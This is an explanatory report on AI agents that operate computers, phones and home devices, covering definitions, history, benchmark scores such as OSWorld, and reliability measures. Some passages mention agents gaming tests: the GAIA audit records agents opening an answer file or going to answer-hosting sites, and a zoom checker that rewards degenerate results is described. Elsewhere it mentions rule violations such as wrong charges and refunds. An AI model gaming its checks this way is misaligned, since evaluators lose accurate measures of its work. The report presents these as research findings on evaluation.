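# AI agents that act on phones, computers and home devices: whether they have arrived, and what would make them reliable

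## What these agents are and what counts as arrival

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, running in a loop. It observes a situation, chooses an action, carries it out through software and observes the result, repeating until something stops it. This report covers agents that work on devices people already own. They click through websites, edit files, tap through phone apps or adjust the heating for someone who has described the desired result in ordinary words. Many people forecast that such agents would arrive in the mid-2020s, defined here as 2024 to 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others released products in those years. Whether these products count as arrival depends on what "arrival" means and how often an agent can fail before its user has to supervise it.

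Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment to next week, after four o'clock. The model only produces output, and the software around it, called the harness, turns some of that output into actions. The harness sends the model the request, a list of the available tools and perhaps a picture of the screen. The model outputs a tool call, which specifies one action, such as opening the clinic's website. The harness performs the action and sends back a new picture, and the model outputs the next call, such as a click on "Reschedule". The text sent to the model each time includes the earlier steps, which gives the agent a short-term memory of the task. This loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the harness reaches its limit on the number of steps.

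Willison's *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) offers this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). Willison, a programmer, had avoided the word for years and had collected 211 competing definitions of it. Another definition still in wide use appears in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), which launched the company's first browser agent and described agents as AIs "capable of doing work for you independently". Willison's definition includes an agent whose user approves every click, while OpenAI's requires independence, so whether agents have arrived depends in good part on which definition is used.

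### Chatbots, voice assistants and scripts

A chatbot answers a request and then waits, but an agent can also take action. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, illustrates the difference with email. A chatbot helps to draft the message, while an agent could in theory read a colleague's note, work out a reply and send it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that an agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice mostly hurts when a person acts on it. Their index documents 30 widely used agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. It also shows that the boundary between chatbots and agents has blurred. One chat window may now handle both a trivia question and a purchase, and users may not foresee which requests will set off real actions.

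Older voice assistants could act, but only in ways their developers had prepared. The software matched a sentence to one of a fixed set of commands, such as setting a timer or calling a contact, filled in the details and ran the code for that command. If a request matched no command, the assistant searched the web or said it couldn't help. Later versions could chain commands together. *Chapter 1. Voice Revolution*, a guide to these assistants for librarians, describes "routines" in which the words "Hey Google, good morning" start a list of steps the user has chosen beforehand, such as adjusting the lights and thermostat and then giving a weather report. The assistant still follows a preset list rather than choosing what to do next.

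A routine is a small case of scripted automation, in which a person writes the steps in advance and the computer follows them. Adding a language model to the script does not make it an agent. *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, in which code written beforehand decides which step comes next even if a model carries out some of the steps, from agents, in which the model directs the process itself. If the dentist's website has added a question about insurance since last month, a script stops or types the wrong thing into the box, while an agent might be able to read the question and answer it. However, nobody can list beforehand everything the agent might do. Anthropic recommends workflows where a task is well defined and predictability matters, and warns that an agent's autonomy brings higher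 costs and errors that can compound.

Staufer and colleagues needed a more practical test because they had to decide which products to include. A product had to do most of a task without continuous input from the user, pursue a high-level goal, change something in the world and cope with loosely worded requests. In practice, this meant at least three tool calls without help, permission to write to a computer, and some choice over which tools to use. A voice assistant that sets a timer meets almost none of these requirements.

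An agent can operate other software through the screen or through a connector, a direct software link to a service. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the task of putting a one-hour meeting into Google Calendar. With a connector, the agent creates the event in a single call. A computer-use agent, which works through the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does, opens the calendar page, finds the day, fills in the fields and clicks to save. The connector is faster and breaks less often, but it exists only where a developer has built one and covers only the functions that developer chose to expose. The screen gives an agent access to nearly everything a person can see. OpenAI promoted this advantage in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), saying that a model that had learned to use buttons, menus and text fields would need no special link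 to each website. But using the screen takes more steps, and a pop-up or a redesigned page can derail the agent. Some agents also write and run code. *HybridCUA* (2026), for instance, describes a method for training agents to switch between the screen and typed commands. Products increasingly combine these routes. Each of OpenAI's Dots has its own cloud computer and browser as well as links to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026).

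### A short chronology

Voice assistants reached a mass-market phone in 2011. On October 4, Apple announced the iPhone 4S with Siri, which it advertised as a way to make calls, send messages, and schedule meetings and reminders by speaking (Apple, 2011).

The first agents to attract wide attention were experiments released in 2023. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on March 30. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to break a goal into smaller tasks and work through them with web browsing and file tools. It quickly became popular on the code-sharing site GitHub.

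Developers could start building agents that use a computer through its screen when Anthropic opened a public beta on October 22, 2024. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the company called the feature experimental and described a model that looks at a screen, moves a cursor, clicks and types. OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, on January 23, 2025, at first only to US subscribers to its Pro plan. That July, OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT as "agent mode".

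Always-on personal agents, which keep working after the user closes the conversation, appeared in autumn 2026. Meta launched Muse on September 8 and OpenAI unveiled Dots on September 29.

The tasks companies advertise have changed less than the technology. Apple advertised scheduling meetings in 2011, and OpenAI advertised it for Dots fifteen years later, as CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported. Advertised tasks are therefore poor evidence of whether anything new has arrived.

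### Four meanings of arrival

People who disagree about whether agents have arrived are often answering different questions. At least four are in circulation:

- A demonstration works. The agent completes a task at least once, often a task that its developer picked.
- A product is on sale. Ordinary customers can get hold of the agent and try it on tasks of their own.
- Many people use it, and go on using it once the novelty has gone.
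- People leave it unsupervised on tasks that matter. Nobody checks its actions before they take effect, and a mistake would cost something.

Evidence for one of these meanings is easily mistaken for evidence of another. Staufer and colleagues cite a survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. That figure falls somewhere between the second meaning and the third, because it groups firms with one small pilot with firms that run their billing on agents. Of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' own index, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. This is good evidence that companies are rushing to sell agents, but it shows little about use. To be included, a product had to act as an agent, be open to the public and show some sign of impact, and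 a developer worth at least $1 billion was enough to meet the impact requirement, however few people used the product.

The four meanings don't have to come in order either. A company can sell an agent before it works well, and a business can leave one unsupervised while hardly anyone else is using agents. Six of the 30 products in the index could run with no person involved once set up, starting work when an email came in or a database changed. The browser agent Perplexity Comet gave users no way to intervene between the request and the result. Although it was built for unsupervised use, it would count towards the fourth meaning only if people trusted it with something that mattered. The index can't show whether they did, because Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and developers' replies, which show what a product permits but not what users entrust to it.

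The answer may also differ by device. On a computer, an agent can usually use the browser when no connector exists. On phones, app developers often restrict outside access, as Zhang and colleagues note, so whether an agent can do an errand may depend on companies that had no part in building it. In the home, routines have run unsupervised for years, so an agent there has to do something a fixed list of steps cannot. One could reasonably say that by 2026 agents had arrived on computers in three of the four senses, and in homes in only one.

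### Reliability, and who checks the work

Supervision comes in degrees, which Staufer and colleagues describe with a five-step scale of the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The fourth meaning of arrival depends on the difference between the last two. An approver sees an action before it happens and can refuse it, while an observer sees it happen. The same user can have both roles during a single errand. At its launch, the agent Operator was supposed to ask for approval before it submitted an order or sent an email, but it could click around a shop's website without asking. It therefore makes more sense to ask which actions go unsupervised than to sort whole products into supervised and unsupervised.

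Reliability lets a person move from approving an agent's actions to observing them, and the everyday sense of the word is a fair guide to what it means. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, start from what people expect of a reliable coworker, who gets the same job right today and tomorrow, copes when conditions are not perfect, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can mostly put right. An average success rate doesn't directly measure any of these qualities, but it is still the natural place to begin because it shows how often someone will have to deal with a mistake.

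A small increase in an agent's success rate can greatly reduce how often its user has to clean up after it. If someone gives an agent ten tasks a day, a 95% success rate means a failure every two days on average. At 99%, the agent fails about once every ten days, and at 99.9%, about once every hundred days.

Whether 95% is good enough depends largely on whether someone checks the work first. If each of the ten tasks takes five minutes by hand, doing them all takes 50 minutes a day. If checking the agent's version of each takes one minute, checking all ten and redoing the occasional failure takes about twelve and a half minutes, so an agent that fails every other day still saves three quarters of the time. This assumes that the person catches every mistake, which is optimistic, and that checking is quick. If the only way to check is to watch every click, the saving mostly disappears. Without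 a check, the same agent sends a wrong email, books a wrong date or pays a wrong amount every other day, and the user finds out afterwards, if at all. Rabanser and colleagues call the first situation a reliability "discount", meaning that more errors are tolerable in tools that assist a person because someone reviews the output.

How an agent fails matters as well as how often. If it fails only at one kind of task, such as tasks that involve a calendar, its user soon stops giving it those and can leave it to do the rest unsupervised. Random failures at the same rate are harder to live with, because the user can't safely leave it alone with any task. An agent that stops and reports that it is stuck has also failed, but it does much less harm than one that carries on and orders the wrong thing.

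Rabanser and colleagues think an agent doing high-stakes work unsupervised would need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before it stopped mattering what kind of failures it had. At ten tasks a day, 99.999% means one failure in about 27 years. They also expect each tenfold cut in failures to take about as much work as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would be roughly as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Most household errands don't need that much reliability. An agent that files newsletters can run unsupervised at 99%, even if it misfiles one every ten days, but hardly anyone would accept that failure rate from an agent that pays the rent.

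## How an agent operates a screen

A computer-use agent can move the pointer, click, drag, scroll, type and wait. Nearly every action takes a full cycle of the loop, and each cycle can go wrong in several places. Suppose a user has a spreadsheet of household bills open in LibreOffice, a free office suite, and writes, "The March electricity bill should be 152, not 125. Please fix it and save." The wrong figure is in cell B4.

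1. The harness captures the screen and sends it to the model, usually as a picture. Some harnesses send the accessibility tree as well or instead. This is the text description of on-screen elements that an operating system or browser keeps for screen readers, and in it the Save button is a line of text with a name and a position. A picture contains whatever a person would see, but harnesses often shrink it to save money, and small digits can blur. The tree has exact text, but it may lack anything the program's developers forgot to label.
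2. The model works out what state the machine is in and what remains to be done. It may go wrong here if the sheet has two rows for March, one for gas and one for electricity.
3. The model chooses an action. Clicking the cell once and typing replaces the old figure. Double-clicking and typing can add to it, which turns 125 into 125152.
4. The model turns the intention "click cell B4" into a place on the screen, such as 412 pixels across and 318 down. This step is grounding. A spreadsheet row may be only about 20 pixels high, so a small error puts the new figure into April's bill.
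5. The harness moves the pointer and clicks. If an update notice has popped up since the harness captured the screen, the click lands on the notice instead.
6. The harness captures the screen again. The new picture is the model's main evidence that the click worked.

The agent needs a few more actions to type the number, press Enter and press Ctrl+S. LibreOffice may then ask whether to keep the file in Excel's format. If the agent stops without answering, the file will still contain the wrong figure even though the screen shows the right one.

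### Grounding

Models have become much better at finding the right spot on a screen. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests grounding on screenshots of professional software full of small targets. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%.

Tests on still pictures can't measure how well a model does when each click changes the screen. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 smaller goals and measures how often each kind of action makes progress towards one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made progress with 92.5% of its clicks and about the same share of its keyboard actions. Only 74.3% of its drags and other pointer movements helped, probably in part because a drag needs two correct positions instead of one. MiniMax M3, which anyone can download, made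 progress with just 39.0% of its clicks. In one run, it tried to close a window and missed the x in the corner.

These percentages are rough. A well-aimed click on the wrong button also counts as no progress. The judge was another AI model, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers much less closely on progress than on whether a goal was complete.

A missed click doesn't have to ruin the task, because the next picture shows that B4 isn't selected and the agent can try again. But an agent can also go a long time without making progress. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed every goal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A test that checks only the result would count that run as a success.

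### How models learn to use a computer

Developers commonly train this skill in two stages, starting with imitation. They collect recordings of people using computers and break each one into an instruction, a picture of the screen and the action the person took next. The model learns to predict that action, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) credited the success of the leading models of the time mainly to large amounts of such data. But skilled people seldom click the wrong cell, so the recordings give the model few examples of how to recover from that mistake.

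In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model can learn from its own mistakes. The developer opens the bills spreadsheet in a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a computer. The model attempts the task many times. After each attempt, a script opens the saved file and checks whether B4 contains 152. Training then makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. Because no person has to grade the attempts, a developer can run many virtual machines at once.

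The method works only as well as its checks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a task in which the user wants to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet magnified to 260%. The script tested only whether the zoom level had gone down, so shrinking the sheet to an unreadable 10% would have passed. Training a model against this script would reward that result as much as a sensible size.

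Models also do best in the kinds of software they have practised on. Wang and colleagues tested some tasks in less common applications and others on less common versions of Linux, the free operating system. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash Next completed 66.7% of the application tasks and 32.9% of the Linux tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 82.1% to 60.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Linux tasks. The comparison isn't exact because the two groups contain different tasks. Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the drops, which is that few people use these versions of Linux at work, so developers have little commercial reason to train for them. Targeted practice seems to help. Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the share of drags and pointer movements that made progress rose from 41.0% to 74.3%, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that Anthropic trained specifically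 for this.

### OSWorld: from 12% to 86%

The best-known measure of computer use is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 369 tasks. Each task starts a virtual machine in a prepared state and gives the agent an instruction, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. When the agent stops, a script checks the machine's final state. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, and the agent passes these only by saying so. Most evaluations omit eight tasks that need a Google Drive account, leaving 361.

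In 2024 the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. Xie and colleagues blamed the models' failures mainly on poor grounding, which is the ability to locate the right element on the screen, and on not knowing how particular programs work.

Errors in the test caused some of the failures. By July 2025 AI companies and other users had reported about 300 problems to XLANG Lab, the group at the University of Hong Kong that maintains OSWorld. Several websites blocked agents as bots. Speedtest.net had removed an export button that one task depended on. In some tasks the setup script pressed the down key eight times to position the cursor, and if the document hadn't finished loading, the agent started with the cursor in the wrong place. Some scoring scripts rejected correct work. One task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, and an agent could fail because of how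 it had treated the blank line between them.

About ten people spent two months on the repairs, mostly changing the checks rather than the tasks. XLANG Lab had already spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before their release. It concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined". This is a problem for training as well as testing, because reinforcement learning needs far more of the same kind of checking scripts.

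Scores on the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, rose quickly. In July 2025 the best model working through the screen alone was Claude Sonnet 4, at 43.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62.9% that October, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72.1% in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5 86.0% in August 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces all four figures from XLANG Lab's table of verified results. The Chinese company Intelligence Indeed has the highest score in the table, 90.2%, with a system that could also write code.

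Scores seem to have levelled off since then. In October, the top score on Steel.dev, which tracks published results, was 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, dated August 3. Attention has also moved to other tests. OpenAI reported a score for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a separate test with much longer tasks, but not on the original OSWorld.

Small differences between these scores mean very little, because one percentage point is fewer than four tasks and the 86.0% comes from a single run. Anthropic's own figure for Claude Fable 5 was 85.0%, according to a table in R&D World (2026). Changing the harness can affect a score by more than the gap between rival models. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic first reported 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and replaced that figure after revising its harness. The later score in R&D World's table is 85.4%.

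### What an OSWorld score leaves out

An agent can pass much of the OSWorld benchmark without using the screen as a person would. In 2025 one reviewer at Epoch AI went through every task, and a second checked a random sample. About 15% of the tasks needed only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In another 30%, a script could replace much of the clicking. A rising score may therefore reflect better programming as much as better use of menus and buttons.

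The reviewers also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. If that is still roughly true, a score around 90% is close to the most the test can usefully measure. This limit is approximate because some faulty checks accept wrong answers and XLANG Lab has kept making repairs. Those repairs also make scores hard to compare over time. Another 10% or so of the instructions had changed between July 2025 and the review, and correcting an accidentally impossible task raises scores even if the models stay the same.

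Other tasks depend on guessing what the user meant. In one, the agent must "align" a text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. The two reviewers disagreed about whether the wording was clear enough. People often give instructions like this, so an agent needs to handle them, but interpreting them is a different skill from operating the program.

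Claude Fable 5's score of 86%, against 72% for people, also doesn't show that it uses a computer better than they do. The human figure comes from college students who attempted the original tasks, with their faults. Epoch AI suspects that many of the slower attempts came from people learning unfamiliar programs as they went. The tasks are short, with a median of six actions, and the students' median time was two minutes. A high score shows that an agent can do many small jobs in common Linux programs, which is an advance on 2024, when the best model failed nearly nine times out of ten.

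Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), a company's argument for a different approach, goes further. It attributes inflated scores to tests that mostly used static screens with clean text descriptions, unlike the messy interfaces of ordinary software. This criticism only partly applies to OSWorld, where about a tenth of the tasks rely on live websites and a third involve more than one program. A bigger problem for anyone thinking of leaving an agent unsupervised is that the scripts check only the end state they were written to look for, so an agent that damaged another file while correcting B4 could still pass.

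### The screen, a connector or code

Since scripts can do so much of OSWorld, code belongs in the comparison alongside the screen and connectors.

| | Screen | Connector | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Slow, with a call to the model for nearly every action | Fast, often a single call | Fast, since one script can make hundreds of changes |
| Cost | Rises with the number of steps | Low per task once a developer has built the link | Low if the script works early on |
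| Coverage | Nearly everything a person can see | Only the functions the service exposes | Files and programs that commands can reach |
| Typical failure | A missed click, a pop-up or a page that is still loading | A missing function or an expired login | The wrong file or the wrong range of cells |

Code helps most with repetitive work. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to fill every blank in a block of 120 cells with the value above it. This could take dozens of actions on the screen, while a short script does it in one. Epoch AI found that systems with a tool for running code scored considerably higher on OSWorld than those with only the screen. It also saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets by script. In XLANG Lab's results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% through the screen alone, as Yutori lists it, and 81.5% in a harness from the company Pointer that let it write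 code. The code may not account for all of the difference, because Pointer's harness probably differed in other ways.

But code can fail in ways that are harder to see. Suppose the agent fixes the electricity bill by editing the file directly while LibreOffice still has the old version open. The file is correct, but the user's screen still shows 125. If the user then changes another bill and saves, LibreOffice may overwrite the correction. A script that edits the wrong range of cells can also do far more damage in one step than a misplaced click.

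Screen control is most useful where neither of the other routes exists. TechRadar concluded from the launch of GPT-6 Astra that businesses may not need purpose-built connectors to automate parts of their work. That could well be true of an old customer database that nobody will build a connector for.

### Speed and cost

In 2025 agents were often too slow to be worth using. For *OSWorld-Human* (2025), Abhyankar and colleagues had people work out an efficient route through each OSWorld task. Most tasks needed fewer than ten actions, according to Epoch AI, yet agents could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finished in a few. Most of the delay came from calls to the model. The record of earlier steps sent with each call keeps growing, so a late step could take three times as long as an early one.

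Launch documents from late 2026 describe much faster agents. OpenAI estimated by simulation that GPT-6 Astra would take roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours for these tasks, according to Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra is therefore probably faster than a person, though OpenAI ran only the tasks that work offline. The agent also often leaves part of the job undone, meeting an average of 72.6% of the checked requirements per task.

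OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra with an updated harness completes the shorter web tasks in Mind2Web, a test of website use, 1.9 times as fast as its previous setup. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic promises output up to 30% faster than the previous version's. An optional fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. Faster output shortens only the model's part of each cycle, so the agent still has to wait for slow pages to load.

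An agent's speed matters more when someone has to watch it. Someone who hands over 1.6 hours of work and supervises a 40-minute run saves less than an hour. If the agent can work alone, that person saves nearly all 1.6 hours, and a 75-minute run would be almost as good.

Cost varies far more than speed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% of tasks at an average of $9.56 each. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, completed 74.4% at an average of $0.51 each, though it took about seven more steps per task.

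## Succeeding every time, not just once

An agent that succeeds on 70% of its test runs might complete the same seven tasks in ten every time and always fail the other three. Or it might have a 70% chance of completing each task, so nobody can predict which ones it will fail. The first kind of agent is much easier to leave unsupervised, but test publishers often report only the average success rate, which is the same for both.

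Repeating a test won't show whether an agent is consistent on each task if the tester compares only the averages. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle individual parts of an interface, includes two runs of 278 tasks by an agent that used GPT-5 mini and worked from screenshots. The agent passed 52.5% of the tasks both times, but 17.3% of them, or about 48, had a different result in the second run. As many tasks changed from pass to fail as from fail to pass, so the average stayed the same.

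### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures show this kind of variation. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It became popular in tests of code-writing models, where a programmer can generate ten versions of a program and keep one that works. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with tau-bench, a customer service test in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database. One success in ten tries is no use to an airline that wants its agent to give the same correct answer to every customer with the same refund request.

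To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The formula is:

pass^k = the mean over all tasks of C(c,k) / C(n,k)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs and k is 2, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so the task scores 0.6. When k equals n, a task scores 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise, so pass^n is the share of tasks in which the agent succeeded every time.

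For the two agents with a 70% average, the measures come out like this:

| | Every task succeeds 70% of the time | Seven tasks in ten always succeed, three never do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| pass@10 | over 99.99% | 70% |
| pass^3 | 34.3% | 70% |
| pass^10 | 2.8% | 70% |

A wide gap between pass@k and pass^k means that many tasks come out differently from one run to the next.

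For most errands, pass^k is the more relevant number. If an agent pays the electricity bill every month, all twelve payments in a year need to go through, and at 95% reliability per payment the chance of that is only 54%. A high pass@k helps only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt and discard the others, which is possible with drafts of a letter but not with emails that have already been sent.

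### Why an agent succeeds once and fails the next time

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) report that an agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% on all ten, so it solved roughly 42% on some attempts and failed them on others. To find out why, they ran tasks three times under different conditions.

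They started with randomness. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and then picks partly by chance, so the same screen can lead to different clicks. With a setting called temperature at zero, the model always takes the likeliest option. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this with three smaller models, and also removed tiny numerical differences that arise when a server handles several requests together. In a further test, the agent had to follow the same written plan on every run. The first figure in each cell is the average success rate and the second is pass^3, both in percent:

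| Model | Normal randomness | Randomness removed | Randomness removed, fixed plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9 / 22.2 | 29.3 / 16.6 | 31.3 / 21.9 |
| OpenCUA | 22.6 / 12.5 | 25.9 / 18.0 | 26.2 / 18.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3 / 15.2 | 29.0 / 20.5 | 26.4 / 16.9 |

Removing randomness made OpenCUA and UI-TARS more reliable and Qwen less so. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that some randomness helps an agent adapt when the screen differs slightly from what it expects. For example, if the model's most likely click is correct, always choosing it prevents occasional mistakes. But if that click lands just beside the button, the screen doesn't change, and the agent may click the same spot until it runs out of steps. A little randomness would eventually make it try something else. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, so it remains a plausible guess.

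Even with randomness removed, pass^3 stayed well below the average success rate for all three models. If the agent and the computer behaved identically every time, the two figures would be equal. Much of the remaining variation probably comes from the computer, for example when a page loads a second later than before.

The next test changed the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, none of which should matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of tasks in all three runs when the desktop was unchanged. When two of the three runs used altered desktops, its score fell to 55.7%. GPT-5 dropped from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance. Kimi K2.5's score barely changed, perhaps because its results already varied so much.

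### Ambiguous instructions

Agents sometimes fail because the request is ambiguous. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to add a note reading "APP" to a slide. Kimi K2.5 attached a comment, but the scoring script checked the speaker notes. In another, the agent has to make Times New Roman the default font, which could mean the default for this document or for every future one. GPT-5 changed the open document, but the script checked the program-wide setting. An agent that interprets such a request differently from run to run will pass some runs and fail others, even if it uses the software correctly every time.

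Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried two remedies. They had GPT-5 rewrite each instruction to spell out what the scoring script would check. Separately, they kept the original wording but gave the agent up to five retries, telling it either just that it had failed or also what was wrong. Here are the results for the three larger models, again as average success rate and pass^3 in percent:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
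| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original instructions | 57.6 / 45.4 | 70.2 / 61.2 | 50.8 / 35.7 |
| Altered desktop | 56.1 / 41.6 | 67.5 / 55.7 | 51.6 / 35.5 |
| Clearer instructions | 68.1 / 57.6 | 73.1 / 67.3 | 55.5 / 38.2 |
| Retries, told only of failure | 64.5 / 55.7 | 73.2 / 66.8 | 62.3 / 49.6 |
| Retries with feedback | 73.0 / 63.2 | 77.4 / 70.6 | 72.7 / 63.4 |

Feedback helped every model and brought Kimi K2.5 almost level with GPT-5. But these gains probably overstate what clearer requests would do for an ordinary user, because the model that rewrote the instructions could see the scoring code, including its mistakes. One task asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but its faulty script accepts exactly three. When the rewritten instruction asked for three, the agent went from failing all three runs to passing all three. In another task, the user wants "Dim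 screen when inactive" turned off. Claude turned off dimming, but the script checked a different setting, and the feedback gave that setting's exact name. The agent had not misunderstood the user in either case. The researchers also had to correct 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand, because 20 had become impossible and five too easy.

Clearer wording did more to raise overall success than to make results repeatable. GPT-5's average rose by 10.5 points and its pass^3 by 12.2, so the gap between them shrank by only 1.7 points, while the gap for Kimi K2.5 grew.

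Retries also require something or someone to detect that the attempt failed. In the experiment, the scoring script checked this. At home, the user has to check, and so is supervising the agent again. If the agent asked "speaker notes or a comment?" before starting, it would interrupt the user once and avoid the failed attempt. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues recommend letting agents ask, though they tested feedback only after a failure.

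Starting from the clearer instructions, the researchers also had a model compare an agent's successful and failed runs and write a plan for the next ones. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi K2.5's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and recovered only to 66.2% after the second. They suspect this is because Claude tends to write code, whose effects often don't appear on the screen, so the model writing the plans may have missed them.

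### Princeton's twelve measures

Pass^k rises whenever an agent gets better at its tasks, so it can't show whether the agent has also become more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents used tools rather than operating a screen as a person does. Their tasks were 165 research questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the data format and made tools fail on purpose.

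| Dimension | The measures in it |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Performance when tools fail, when data formats change and when the instruction is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

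Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. This is 1 minus the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), divided by its maximum of 0.25, which occurs when half the runs succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the measure has to be read alongside the success rate. On Princeton University's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80.

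Rabanser and colleagues corrected this formula after four readers spotted a mistake in the first published version. They had used a variance estimate meant for inferring a large population's spread from a small sample, which with five runs inflates the observed variance by a quarter. They then divided it by the largest variance possible at that success rate. For any task with mixed results, the calculation came out below zero and the software replaced it with zero, so four successes in five scored the same as three. Outcome-consistency scores ranged from 30% to 75% across the 14 models in their earlier post, and range from 55% to 87% across the 15 models on the corrected dashboard.

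The best of those scores, 0.87, is roughly what an agent would get if four in five tasks came out the same way every time and each of the rest had one odd result in five runs. Such an agent would be mostly consistent, but for someone who leaves it alone with a daily errand, it matters a great deal whether that errand is one of the inconsistent tasks.

### Reliability has risen less than accuracy

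The overall index is a simple average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. On Princeton University's dashboard, the index ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved moderately over two years on tau-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. They think tau-bench's structured tools may make steady behaviour easier than the open web does.

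The individual measures are more informative than the index. Agents coped well when up to a fifth of their tool calls timed out or returned an error. Rewording a request hurt some of them far more, with scores on this measure ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. The newest models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

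An audit found that agents tested on GAIA could open a file containing the answers, and that some went straight to websites that host them. The researchers blocked these routes before producing their final results.

### Knowing which tasks will go wrong

An unreliable agent would be easier to use if it could tell when it had probably failed. To test whether agents can do this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each one to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100 after finishing a task.

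Calibration is how closely those ratings match the agent's actual success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% succeeded. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. The researchers measured it by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher rating. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that says "70%" after every task and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which tasks to check.

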